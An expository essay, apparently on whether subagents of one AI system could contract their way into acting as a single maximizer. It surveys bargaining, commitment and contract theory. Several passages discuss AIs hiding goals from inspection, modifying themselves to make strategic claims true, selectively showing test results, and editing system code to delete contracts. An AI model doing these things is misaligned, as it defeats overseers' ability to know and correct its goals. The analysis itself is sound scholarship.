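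The theorem requires the two ranges to overlap. Suppose John knows that the switch costs David between $0.50 and $1.50, and David knows that it is worth between $1.50 and $2.50 to John. A fixed price of $1.50 then works every time, although neither knows the other's exact figure. A fixed price can also work when the ranges overlap but have gaps in them. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces a trade only when the seller's valuation is 1 and the buyer's is 3, the one case where trade is worthwhile.

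### More members, shared ownership and early signatures

Subagents often have to make one decision that affects all of them. Suppose a proposed change would either give each member $3 or cost it $1, with equal odds, and only that member knows which. A simple rule works for two members. They make the change if at least one says it would gain, and if only one says so, that member pays the other $1. A member that would gain expects $2.50 if it is honest and $2 if it pretends it would lose.

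With a hundred members, the change is worthwhile if more than 25 gain from it, and more than 25 almost certainly will. A member that gains can therefore pretend to lose with less than a one-in-a-million chance of blocking the change. Members that lose will agree only if they expect about $1 in compensation, and members that gain can collect the same amount by posing as losers. So the group would have to pay every member about $1, and nobody is left to supply the $100.

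Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a general version. If everyone must agree and their valuations are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group adopts a worthwhile change goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the change is worthwhile.

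Adding members has the opposite effect when they trade things they can own separately. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) explained in its background to that year's economics prize that auctions in which buyers and sellers both name prices become more efficient as traders join. With uniformly distributed valuations and six traders on each side, such an auction captures over 99% of the possible gains from trade. Subagents that divide up computing time might resemble these traders, but if they share one body or one plan, they are closer to the hundred members with vetoes.

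Who owns what at the start also matters. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, consider partners who each own a share of something that only one of them can keep. If the partners' valuations are independent and come from the same distribution, some procedure always gives it to whoever values it most when the shares are equal, but no procedure does when one partner owns everything. With two partners and uniformly distributed valuations, such a procedure exists as long as neither partner owns more than about 79%.

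In the procedure for two equal partners, both submit bids, and the higher bidder takes the object and pays the other the difference between the bids. With uniform valuations, each does best to bid half the square of its valuation. A partner who values the object at 0.8 bids 0.32, and one who values it at 0.4 bids 0.08. The first pays 0.24 and keeps the object, which leaves him with 0.56 instead of a half-share worth 0.4. The second gets 0.24 for a half-share worth 0.2 to her. (The terms are not always so kind. If she had valued it at 0.7, she would have received only 0.075, though before seeing his bid she would have expected 0.41.)

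Equal shares help because a partner whose valuation is in the middle of the range doesn't know whether she will end up buying or selling. Buyers want to understate their valuations and sellers want to overstate them, so someone who may be either has no clear direction in which to lie. When valuations are secret, then, the initial rights can affect whether the outcome is efficient, unlike in the Coase theorem.

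Cramton and colleagues were considering a US government plan to award mobile-phone licences by lottery. They advised applicants to make a deal before the draw, when each in effect owned an equal share, because afterwards a single owner would have to bargain with everyone else. Alice and Bob are in the same position before they toss a coin for the cake. A group can therefore reach an efficient deal more easily when its default is a fair draw for control than when its default gives control to a single member.

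Members can also sign before they know their own valuations. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, showed that if the members' beliefs about each other meet a compatibility condition, a procedure can be efficient, reward honesty and need no outside money. For the buyer and seller with uniform valuations, one such procedure transfers the object whenever the buyer reports the higher valuation. The buyer pays the seller 1/4 plus half of the amount obtained by subtracting the square of the seller's report from the square of the buyer's, whether or not the object is transferred.

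Suppose the buyer's true valuation is 0.5. If he reports 0.7, his chance of getting the object rises by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 to him, but he pays 0.12 more. If he reports 0.3, he saves 0.08 and loses 0.1. So he tells the truth, and the seller does too for similar reasons. Before learning their valuations, each expects to gain 1/12, and together they get the full 1/6. But a buyer who learns that he values the object at 0 expects to pay 1/12 and gain nothing, and any buyer with a valuation below about 0.41 would rather leave, so the procedure works only if the buyer signs a binding contract before he learns his valuation.

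### Which case fits subagents of one system?

John and David signed their pizza contract before they knew which offer would come, but David already knew how much he liked anchovy, so they signed too late for this result to apply. A subagent with a built-in goal may know what it wants from the start. But it may not yet know how much a particular resource, such as extra memory next week, will be worth to it, and subagents could make contracts about such resources before they find out.

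If subagents can't leave the system, a designer could impose the procedure on all of them, including those that expect to lose from it. The group would then make efficient decisions. But Wentworth and Lorell's argument relies on every subagent welcoming the contract, so it wouldn't explain why an imposed procedure exists. The explanation would be that someone wanted the group to be efficient.

Another way around the problem is to trade many things at once. Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that negotiations over patents or labor contracts often cover several things together. Suppose the seller has 100 unrelated objects, with uniform valuations as before. The total gain from trade will be close to 16.7, because the differences between objects average out. She can price each object at what it is worth to her and charge the buyer a single fee for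 the right to buy at those prices. If she wants more, she should raise the fee rather than the prices, because higher prices prevent worthwhile sales. Subagents that make thousands of decisions together could do something similar. This fails if one hidden fact, such as how badly a subagent wants a certain goal, affects all the valuations, because they then vary together and don't average out.

Subagents inside one system may also know each other well. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1984) finds that bargaining becomes less efficient as preferences become more uncertain. In the uniform case, if both valuations lie in a range one-tenth as wide, the expected loss is one-tenth as large. The loss is still 16% of the possible gain, because the possible gain shrinks in the same proportion. So good mutual knowledge makes the losses small but doesn't remove them.

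### Lying, and making the lie true

Ngo objects that members of a group that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities have a reason to lie. Suppose the weights are equal and utilities are measured in dollars. Pepperoni is worth $2 to David and $3 to John, for a total of $5, while anchovy is worth $3 to David and $1 to John, for a total of $4. If David claims that anchovy is worth $5 to him, its total rises to $6, and he gets the pizza he prefers. John can respond by exaggerating even more. Sudhir noted that finding a mechanism to maximize the weighted sum is a separate problem, but Myerson and Satterthwaite show that it sometimes has no complete solution.

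Checking each member's goals wouldn't be enough either, as Ngo pointed out in an exchange with readers. A member that claims it will get very angry without a larger share of cake could change itself to make the claim true, and would then pass any inspection.

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10, get nothing if they fail to agree, and share the gains from agreement equally. Each gets $5. Now Alice changes herself so that walking away gives her satisfaction worth $4. Only $6 is left to gain from a deal, so she gets $4 + $3 = $7 and Bob gets $3. By her original values, she is $2 better off. If Bob makes the same change, they are back to $5 each. If both make walking away worth $6, no division of the $10 satisfies both, and they end up with no money.

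One reader replied that a deal should depend on the members' original goals, which each side could reconstruct from records of how the other was trained. The reader thought a superintelligent AI could probably guess those goals well even without the records. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent opponent can put as much effort into deception as the AI puts into detecting it. An AI's behavior before it became so capable is some evidence of its goals, but it is hard to tell an AI that has sincerely changed from one that has learned to hide goals others dislike.

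The guess doesn't have to be exact, though. The fixed price works if John can narrow David's cost to between $0.50 and $1.50. Training records might support rough estimates like this, which would let subagents make contracts with large gains but not those with small ones. For a neural network, even a rough estimate is uncertain, because the records contain only the data and the rewards, and networks with different goals could have earned the same rewards.

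Another reader expected AIs to develop ways of revealing their internals to each other under agreed conditions. The reader argued that AIs able to give up deception would do so, because they would get the best outcome instead of the second best. In a related proposal, AIs build a joint successor under shared supervision. Ngo replied that such schemes work when the code contains an explicit utility function that others can read and combine, but that the original problem remains if the code is a neural network nobody can interpret. He thinks mergers depend more on legible goals than on whether the parties maximize expected utility. Companies, for example, merge fairly easily because shareholder value is a simple goal to combine.

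### Showing evidence on conditions

Even subagents with perfect evidence may not want to show it. If David can prove that the switch costs him exactly $1, John may offer him $1.01. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which the party that learns the secret takes the whole gain. It finds that having evidence to disclose can leave someone worse off than having none.

David's silence can reveal his cost, however. If it were $1.50, the most he could plausibly claim, he would want to prove it, so John infers from his silence that it is lower. If it were $1.40, David would then want to prove that, and so on down the range. Economists call this unraveling, and it can reveal all the private information even though some people would rather hide theirs.

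*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where unraveling fails. One country demands part of a territory from another, whose army may be strong or weak. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong defender would win a war 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, and that war costs each side a tenth of the territory's value. A strong defender will then accept no less than 0.7 of the territory, and a weak one no less than 0.2. If the attacker thinks the defender is probably weak, it offers 0.2, and a strong defender fights. Inspectors could prevent the war by confirming the defender's strength, but the strong defender keeps them out because they would also discover a weak point that the attacker could exploit.

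The solution is to make disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to do. The defender's program reveals its strength only to a program that is bound to offer, say, 0.8 and to leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such commitments, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. This includes efficient outcomes that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out. Lying isn't a problem, because each program acts on verified facts and refuses to cooperate with one that won't disclose.

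If each program waited to see whether the other would cooperate, they might wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore use a shared random signal to make the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, so that the chain of checks is guaranteed to end. A cheater can exploit this slightly. If the probability is 1%, the cheater can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

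The theorem shows that efficient agreements are possible, but not that the players will reach them, because many inefficient outcomes are also stable. DiGiovanni and Clifton call the framework an idealized standard and acknowledge that current AI systems lack the transparency it requires. A program that shows its code may also reveal its private information. To prevent this, they suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the programs inspect each other in a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything.

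Neural networks don't come with such modules. A network's commitments may be implicit in its weights, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible systems. Subagents within one network would share an architecture, but they may not correspond to separate parts that could be shown to anyone.

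An opaque network could offer test results instead of code, but it might hide the unflattering ones. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyzes someone who publicly commits to one test but can privately run more and choose which results to show. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra tests were possible, and this person could benefit from hiding results, they can never do as well as someone known to run only the one test. David might show John a test in which he strongly preferred anchovy, and John would have to wonder how many other tests David had thrown away.

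Partial transparency can still be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models programs that have some information about each other without seeing all the code. In its Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. But all the players in that game know the payoffs, so the experiments concern whether the programs can trust each other to cooperate, not whether they can learn each other's preferences. Trust is also a problem for conditional disclosure because, as DiGiovanni and Clifton point out, a subagent that shows its code still has to prove that this code controls its behavior.

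## What makes subagents keep a deal

Suppose Alice and Bob agreed to toss a coin for a cake that nobody can cut, and Bob lost. The contract was worth half a cake to him before the toss and is worth nothing to him now. If he fights Alice for the cake, he has an even chance of winning, but each of them loses the equivalent of a fifth of a cake by fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 0.3 of a cake to him, so he would rather fight than accept the result. Alice would do the same if she had lost. If both foresee this before the toss, they expect a fight however the coin lands, and each expects 0.3 of a cake instead of 0.5.

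Countries that want the same indivisible prize, such as a holy site, are in a similar position. They could draw lots, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out, but the loser might still have the army to take the prize. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems, in which the parties can find a deal but can't trust each other to keep it.

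John and David have this problem whenever one of them has to allow the swap. He loses 1 unit of utility by allowing it, and by then his reason for signing the contract no longer applies.

### Penalties and future dinners

An outside enforcer can make breaking the deal worse for a subagent than keeping it. If the enforcer catches every breach, any penalty above 1 will hold John and David to their contract. If it catches half, the penalty has to be above 2. People can use courts for this. Subagents in one machine might have a designer who monitors them, or another part of the system that can overrule them.

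But the enforcer may have interests of its own. Acemoglu (2002) points out in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that the state enforces most contracts, so nobody can enforce a contract against the people who control the state. If John decides when to impose the penalty, David can expect John to penalize him for breaking the deal, but not to penalize himself.

Without an enforcer, the prospect of future deals may be enough. Suppose a subagent can gain g by breaking a deal once, after which its partner will never deal with it again. If the deal is worth v to it in each period and its discount factor is δ, it loses δv from the next period, δ²v from the one after, and so on. These losses add up to δv/(1 − δ), so the deal holds if

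g ≤ δv/(1 − δ).

Suppose John and David have dinner every evening and the two offers are equally likely. The contract is worth 0.5 per evening to each of them, and whoever has to give way would gain 1 by refusing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future dinners are worth 0.9 × 0.5/0.1 = 4.5, so both keep the deal. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth only 0.5, so whoever has to give way refuses. The deal holds if the discount factor is above 2/3. If every dinner has a 30% chance of being the last, a discount factor of 0.9 is effectively 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is too low.

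Impatience can even improve a subagent's terms, because an impatient subagent may need a larger gain to keep the contract. Suppose John's discount factor is 0.9 and David's is 0.6. David values the future dinners at 0.75 and would break the contract. But if a random draw each evening excuses him from giving way 35% of the time, his gain rises to 0.675 per evening, and he values the future dinners at just over 1, which is enough for him to keep the contract. John's gain falls to 0.15 per evening, but he is patient enough to value the future dinners at 1.35, so he keeps the contract too.

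The prospect of future dealings protects small, frequent trades much better than rare, large ones. If David could gain 10 by breaking the contract one evening, the threat of losing future dinners worth 4.5 wouldn't stop him.

### When one side can take everything

Repetition also fails to enforce a deal when a breach leaves the victim unable to respond. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Even if they expect to meet many times, neither can threaten to retaliate after being killed.

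The same can happen between countries if striking first is a large enough advantage. Suppose whoever attacks first wins the prize 70% of the time, and fighting does each side damage worth 10% of the prize. Each side will then attack unless it gets at least 60% of the prize, and no division can give both that much. Fearon doubts this has often caused wars by itself, and thinks shifts in power have mattered more.

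A shift in power can cause a war. Suppose two countries divide a benefit of 1 in each period, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. A war lowers each country's payoff by 1, and the winner takes the whole benefit from then on. The rising country has a 30% chance of winning a war now and an 80% chance from the next period on.

| Outcome | Total for the rising country | Total for the declining country |
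|---|---|---|
| War now | 2 | 6 |
| Peace, with the rising country setting the terms later | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| A permanent split of 35% and 65% | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Both countries prefer the permanent split to war. But once the rising country is stronger, it can demand 90% of the benefit, because the declining country will accept 10% rather than fight. Even if the declining country gets everything in the current period, peace is worth only 1.9 to it in total, so it attacks now.

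In Fearon's model, the declining country attacks if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising country's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining country's cost of war. In the example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01, so the declining country attacks. It does so to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither country is hiding anything and it has no need to fear an attack.

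The rising country can prevent the war by giving up some of its future strength. If it limits its later chance of winning to 34%, the declining country will accept peace, and the rising country will get almost 4 instead of 2. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Fearon interprets this practice as a remedy of the same kind.

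Some contracts subagents would want to sign shift power by design. Critch and Russell's efficient policy gives more weight to whoever forecasts better, and a contract between a patient subagent and an impatient one shifts weight to the patient one every period. If a larger weight comes with real control over the system, the subagent that gains it could take more than the contract allows. The other subagent then has the same reason to act early as a declining country.

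Buying out the powerful side may not work either. Acemoglu describes a commitment problem on both sides. Rulers can't credibly promise not to use their power while they hold it. If they give it up in return for future payments, the citizens can't credibly promise to keep paying, because the former rulers can no longer make them.

A ruler's concern for reputation can partly replace enforcement, but the resulting deal can be inefficient. Suppose a ruler with a discount factor of 0.5 can seize the whole harvest once, after which the citizens stop farming. The ruler will refrain only if given at least half the harvest every year. The citizens can grow 10 units with effort equivalent to losing 5.5 units, or 6 units with effort equivalent to losing 2. After handing over half, they would be 0.5 worse off growing the larger harvest and 1 better off growing the smaller one. They therefore grow the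 smaller one, though the larger would leave 0.5 more in total after subtracting effort. In Acemoglu's model, the ruler and citizens may even need taxes that discourage investment, to keep output low enough that the ruler isn't tempted to seize it.

### Building a successor together

Subagents might instead change the system so that none of them can break the deal. In the discussion of Ngo's post, a reader described an idea from Tim Freeman called secure joint construction. Two AIs bargain until they agree on the code for a successor. Both monitor the building process, so each can confirm that the new machine runs the agreed code. Then they hand over their resources to it and shut down.

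This would solve the problem of the lost toss. The successor could toss the coin when it starts up and then work only for the winner's goals, which would leave the loser with no means to resist the result.

One proposal for enforcing deals without courts, meant to be simple enough to program, is a construction service for players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program, and the service builds one machine for each distinct program. The players then decide whether to hand their resources to a machine, which makes their moves for them. If both submit the same program, which cooperates when everyone has handed over their resources and defects otherwise, neither gains by keeping their resources. The players still have to bargain over which program to submit.

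Ngo's objection about readable goals applies here too. Two AIs with explicit utility functions can write a weighted sum of them into the successor. But if the successor's code is an opaque neural network, the AIs can watch the construction to confirm which network they installed and still not learn whose interests it will serve.

Ngo also explained why people often refuse to merge completely. A married couple could avoid inconsistent decisions by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's interests into account. But once in power, the dictator would have little incentive to keep doing so. Each spouse therefore keeps some power, even though their decisions sometimes conflict. He thinks countries put up with the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason. Such groups miss some gains that all their members want, because the available ways of getting them would give someone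 too much power. Some arrangements avoid this problem, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

Subagents inside one system may have no construction process to watch and no separate resources to hand over. A subagent would need access to the system's code to write a contract into it, and a subagent that can add a contract may also be able to delete it.

### Keeping a promise that nobody enforces

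Soares thinks sufficiently smart agents can keep some deals without side payments or outside enforcement. In his dialogue with Wentworth, Alice and Bob promised to accept a trade that would give one of them $1,000,000 and cost the other $1. A coin toss would decide who got the money.

Suppose Alice then learns that she is the one who will lose $1. She could avoid the loss by vetoing the trade, and nobody would punish her. Soares argues that she would still accept if she followed a logical decision theory. An agent following such a theory chooses as if its decision also settled every other case where the same reasoning is used or predicted. Alice therefore compares two policies. If she and Bob both veto their losses, they get nothing, whereas if they both accept them, each gains $499,999.50 in expectation.

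This works only if Alice accepting her loss makes it more likely that Bob accepts his, perhaps because they reason alike or can predict each other. If he would accept his loss whatever she did, she would have no reason to accept hers, because she would expect $500,000 from vetoing it, 50 cents more than from accepting it.

The connection can be very weak in this case, because Alice gains a million times as much from Bob's acceptance as she loses from her own. Her policy of accepting only has to raise the chance that he accepts by more than one in a million. With equally likely pizza offers, John and David each gain 2 when the other gives way and lose 1 when they give way themselves, so the chance would have to rise by more than 1/2. Subagents whose decision theory easily gets them Soares's deal might therefore fail to reach an ordinary one, unless they reason very similarly or can see how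 the other will decide. In the dialogue, Wentworth also doubts that traders in today's markets would decide this way even if they knew they could.

### Programs that read each other

Software can make one player's choice depend explicitly on the other's. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who each submit a program to choose for them, where the programs can read each other's text. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the deviator does no better than if both had defected. Neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once.

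John and David could each submit a program of this kind that drops his veto if the other program is identical and keeps it otherwise. With equally likely offers, David would expect 2.5 and John would expect 2. If either submitted a different program, he would expect no more than he gets with both vetoes in place. They still need a computer that both trust to run the programs and carry out the results.

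Comparing text is fragile, because a program with one extra space counts as different. Oesterheld (2018) looked for a sturdier alternative to this exact-copy program in *Robust program equilibrium*. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run each other instead of comparing text, so two programs that behave the same get the same treatment.

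Conditional commitments can also contradict each other. In *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010), two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, and no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. For example, a shop may promise to match the price printed in its competitor's advertisement, because both shops can read that price before they set their own.

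### Perfect commitment can preserve waste

Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players can produce by choosing or randomizing independently, provided each player receives at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. These outcomes include cooperation, but also many that are inefficient.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to outcomes that require a joint lottery. In one of their games, two players can fight or relinquish a prize:

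| Player A | Player B fights | Player B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Without commitments, both fight and get 2 each. If they randomize independently, their highest equal expected payoff is about 3.1 each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8. Tossing a coin to decide who relinquishes would give each an expected 5.

The players can hold the toss without a referee. Each player's commitment contains a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and an action to take if the plans differ. If the plans match, the players add their numbers, drop any whole-number part and use the remainder to draw the outcome. As long as one player picks a number at random, the remainder is random too, so the other player can't rig the toss. If the plans differ, both players fight, so a player who names a different plan gets no more than 2.

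The same method can hold the players to a much worse plan. Suppose both name a plan to fight three-quarters of the time and toss a coin otherwise, which is worth 2.75 to each. If one of them instead names the plan worth 5, the plans don't match and that player gets 2, so neither gains by switching alone. The folk theorem of repeated games, which Kalai, Kalai and colleagues describe in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, gives patient players the same wide range of stable outcomes. Neither perfect commitment nor endless repetition therefore guarantees an efficient result.

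Talking can help subagents agree on a deal. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale happens only if both sign the same one. They would probably fail without speaking, but are fairly likely to succeed after a conversation. Subagents that can talk should also be able to abandon the 2.75 plan together if they haven't locked themselves into it. They would still have to choose among the better plans, which favor different subagents. These theorems also assume that everyone knows the payoffs, which DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure was designed to relax.

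Being able to commit also tempts each side to move first. In another game from Kalai and colleagues, two people want something that only one can have. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, they get nothing. They could settle this fairly by each sealing a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. One person gets the prize if the numbers match, and the other gets it if they don't, so each can expect 2.5 on average.

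But if one person irrevocably commits to insisting before the envelopes are ready, the other does best to yield, and the first gets 3. Both therefore have an incentive to commit first, and if both do so before hearing from each other, they get nothing. If each independently insists with probability 3/5, neither can do better by changing only their own probability. Both then get nothing 52% of the time, and each gets only 1.2 on average.

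In practice, the ability to commit may help more often than it hurts. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas found in a laboratory experiment that groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even when some players had more ways than others. Their subjects were people, who may be less inclined to rush to commit first than a program built to win.

Restricting which commitments the players can make might remove the wasteful outcomes. Xiong (2018) claims in a preliminary paper, *Commitment Design*, that a suitable protocol can always achieve efficiency. But someone has to choose the protocol. If a designer chooses it, the group's efficiency depends on that choice as well as on the members' power to make contracts. If the subagents choose it, they have to reach and keep an agreement about the protocol before it can help them with any other agreement.

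## Contracts that cannot cover every situation

To act as one maximizer, John and David need a single contract that covers every choice they will ever face. Even if both would keep such a contract, they may be unable to write it. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) lists the reasons economists usually give. People can't foresee everything that might happen, describing what they do foresee may cost too much, and a court can enforce the terms only if it can understand them and check the facts.

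A general rule, such as "maximize this weighted sum", spares the parties from writing thousands of clauses, but it doesn't remove the other two problems. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Moore and Hart (1988) point out that the parties may be unable to describe a situation precisely enough for an outsider to verify later that it happened. If David promises to give way whenever John is really hungry, both may know when that is, but an enforcer can't tell.

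Surprises can also make the rule unclear. Ngo observes that agents use the same concepts for their beliefs and their goals, so a change in the concepts changes both. When astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, a subagent that wanted to visit every planet would have had to decide whether Pluto still counted. A contract that gave this subagent's utility a weight of 1/2 wouldn't have settled the question.

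### An investment that nobody makes

A gap in a contract can do harm before the situation it fails to cover arises. Suppose Alice can develop a new sauce for Bob's restaurant. The work would cost her $6, and the sauce would add $10 to his profits. They can't describe the sauce in a contract because she hasn't invented it yet, so they plan to agree on a price once it exists. By then Alice would have spent her $6, and nobody else would want the sauce. They would split the $10 evenly, and she would lose $1. Alice foresees this and never starts, so they miss a joint gain of $4.

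Economists call this the hold-up problem. Alice and Bob hide nothing from each other, and their bargaining costs nothing and always ends in a deal, but the deal comes too late to affect Alice's decision. Bob can't solve the problem by promising $8 for "a good sauce", since a court couldn't tell whether he had received one. Nor can he promise $8 for whatever she brings, since she could bring ketchup and still be paid.

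Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed a remedy in 1986, which Hart and John Moore developed further in 1990. The parties can specify who will make the decisions that the contract leaves open. On this view, owning something means having the right to make those decisions about it. Tirole explains patents in the same way. A prize would spread inventions more cheaply than a patent does. But because nobody can say in advance what an invention will be worth, and people don't trust a judge to decide afterwards, the law gives the inventor control.

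In Tirole's version of the problem, Bob pays nothing for Alice's sauce if he owns whatever she invents. If Alice owns it, he has to buy a licence, and she gets $5, half the sauce's value. Owning the sauce would be enough to make inventing it worthwhile for her if the work cost $4, but not if it cost $6, because she still needs Bob's restaurant to make any money from it. Spending $6 would be worthwhile if a rival restaurant were willing to pay $8 for the sauce, since she could then hold out for $8 from Bob. It would also be worthwhile if she controlled Bob's restaurant, because she could then use the sauce without his consent and keep the whole $10.

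But giving control to Alice takes it from Bob. Suppose he can also make an investment that creates $10, and that each of them keeps all the gains from their own investment if they control the restaurant, but only half if the other does. If Bob's investment costs $4, he will make it for half the gains, so Alice should have control. If it costs $6, only the one in control will invest, and together they gain $4 instead of the $8 they would gain if both invested. They could avoid this by dividing the decisions between them if each investment depends on different decisions. If the decisions are useful only together, dividing them makes things worse. Tirole notes that an inventor who needs the consent of two owners may get only a third of the value, instead of the half they would get with one owner.

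### Subagents with their own departments

Subagents could divide control in the same way. For example, a subagent that spends computing time learning a skill might need some control over when the system uses that skill. Otherwise, the other subagents could demand most of the benefit after it had spent the time.

Subagents can also divide control over problems instead of making a contract about outcomes. In the two problems that showed the danger of separate deals, the first subagent had 9 units at stake in problem 1 and 2 in problem 2, and the second had the reverse. If each controls the problem where it has 9 at stake, each gets 10 in total. If they swap control, each gets 3. To choose the better division, the subagents only have to know which of them has more at stake in each problem.

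Suppose a third problem arises that nobody foresaw, with options worth (1, 0) and (0, 10). The first subagent happens to control this decision and chooses (1, 0). This choice maximizes a weighted sum only if the first subagent's weight is at least 10/11. But the second subagent's choice of (0, 10) over (2, 1) in problem 2 requires that weight to be at most 9/11, so no fixed weights fit both choices. If the second subagent has something to offer, it can trade for control of the decision. Without such side payments, the group acts like one maximizer only to the extent that its members guessed correctly when they divided the decisions.

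### Contracts about payoffs

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, found a tension in this account of ownership. Alice supposedly can't describe the sauce, yet she knows that it will be worth $10 and that she will end up $1 short. If she can foresee payoffs this well, she and Bob can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

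For example, they could agree that Alice will describe a sauce once she has one, and that Bob can then buy it for $8 or refuse it and pay nothing. He will accept a sauce worth $10 and refuse ketchup. Alice does the work and ends up $2 ahead, although nobody described the sauce beforehand.

If they don't know how much the sauce will be worth, the contract could set the price at 80% of its value to Bob, but he would then be tempted to understate that value. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) describes a procedure that keeps both sides honest, as long as each can see what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose the sauce is worth $10 to Bob and he claims it is worth $7. Alice can challenge him. He then pays her a fine and chooses between going without the sauce and buying it for $8.50. He would go without it if it were worth $7, but since it is worth $10,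 he buys it, which exposes his lie. If he had gone without it, Alice would have paid a fine twice as large as his. She therefore challenges him only when he lies, so he has no reason to lie.

Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, parties who can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs do as well as if they could describe every event in advance. The conditions exclude some ordinary cases. In one of their examples, a widget comes out blue if its maker worked hard and red if he didn't, and nobody cares about the color. Parties who foresaw the colors could agree to pay only for blue widgets. If they didn't foresee them, no contract based on their payoffs could replace that agreement, because everyone's preferences are the same whichever color appears.

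This result supports the argument that contracts turn a group into one maximizer. John and David don't need to know in advance which pizzas somebody will invent. They can agree to announce their utilities for each new pizza, challenge each other's claims, and choose the pizza with the highest weighted sum of utilities. But each must be able to see the other's utilities, or they will again face the problem of hidden valuations. They must also know the probabilities of their possible payoffs when they agree on the weights.

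### When the parties can change their minds

The $8 contract fails if Alice and Bob can renegotiate. Suppose Bob refuses the sauce although it is worth $10 to him. The contract gives him no sauce and Alice no money, but both would still gain from a sale, so they bargain again, split the $10 evenly, and he pays $5. Bob will therefore refuse any price above $5. Tirole shows that if the two can always renegotiate, and neither can pay more than they have, no contract will give Alice more than half the value, which she already gets by owning the sauce.

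Renegotiation also undermines Maskin's fines. If Alice's fine for a failed challenge went to Bob, he would pretend not to want the sauce in order to collect the fine, so it has to go to an outsider. But just before she pays, she and Bob would both rather split the money between themselves, and his share could tempt him to make a justified challenge fail.

*Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) considers parties who can make many different trades, only one of which will turn out to be worthwhile. As the number of possible trades grows, the best long-term contract becomes barely better than no contract. In *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, Hart and Moore (1999) reply to Maskin and Tirole with a model that gives incomplete contracts a rigorous foundation. According to Maskin, elaborate procedures like his achieve nothing in that model.

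Alice and Bob could try to forbid renegotiation. Tirole imagines two economists arguing about whether a court would enforce such a ban. One thinks it wouldn't block a sale that both sides wanted, partly because it couldn't tell the sale from a new trade that nobody had foreseen. The other replies that courts jail people even though doing so is wasteful once the crime is over. Subagents might bind themselves more easily if they can write code that blocks all later changes. But the same code would hold them to the contract even when their forecasts had been badly wrong.

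Maskin's solution is to replace Alice's fine with a coin toss in which she either wins a large sum from Bob or loses the same sum to him. The toss gives Bob nothing on average, so he has no reason to bring it about, but it deters Alice if she dislikes risk. If the stakes were in cake, it wouldn't deter someone whose utility is the amount of cake she gets, as in Ngo's example. Maskin also concedes that people may be unable to foresee their payoffs as well as his procedure requires. He suggests that limited reasoning ability could explain why contracts have gaps, but in 2002 he knew of no useful model of such limits.

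### Contracts and resentment

Hart and Moore (2008) proposed instead that a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. Someone who gets less than that feels aggrieved and follows the letter of the contract but not its spirit, which hurts the other party. *More Is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2024) uses this idea to explain why people write contracts that leave out events they could easily describe, such as a pandemic.

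Suppose a seller may have to supply an extra part that nobody planned for. It would cost her $40 and be worth $50 to the buyer. If the contract doesn't mention the part, and both think splitting the $10 gain evenly is fair, they agree on $45 and neither resents it.

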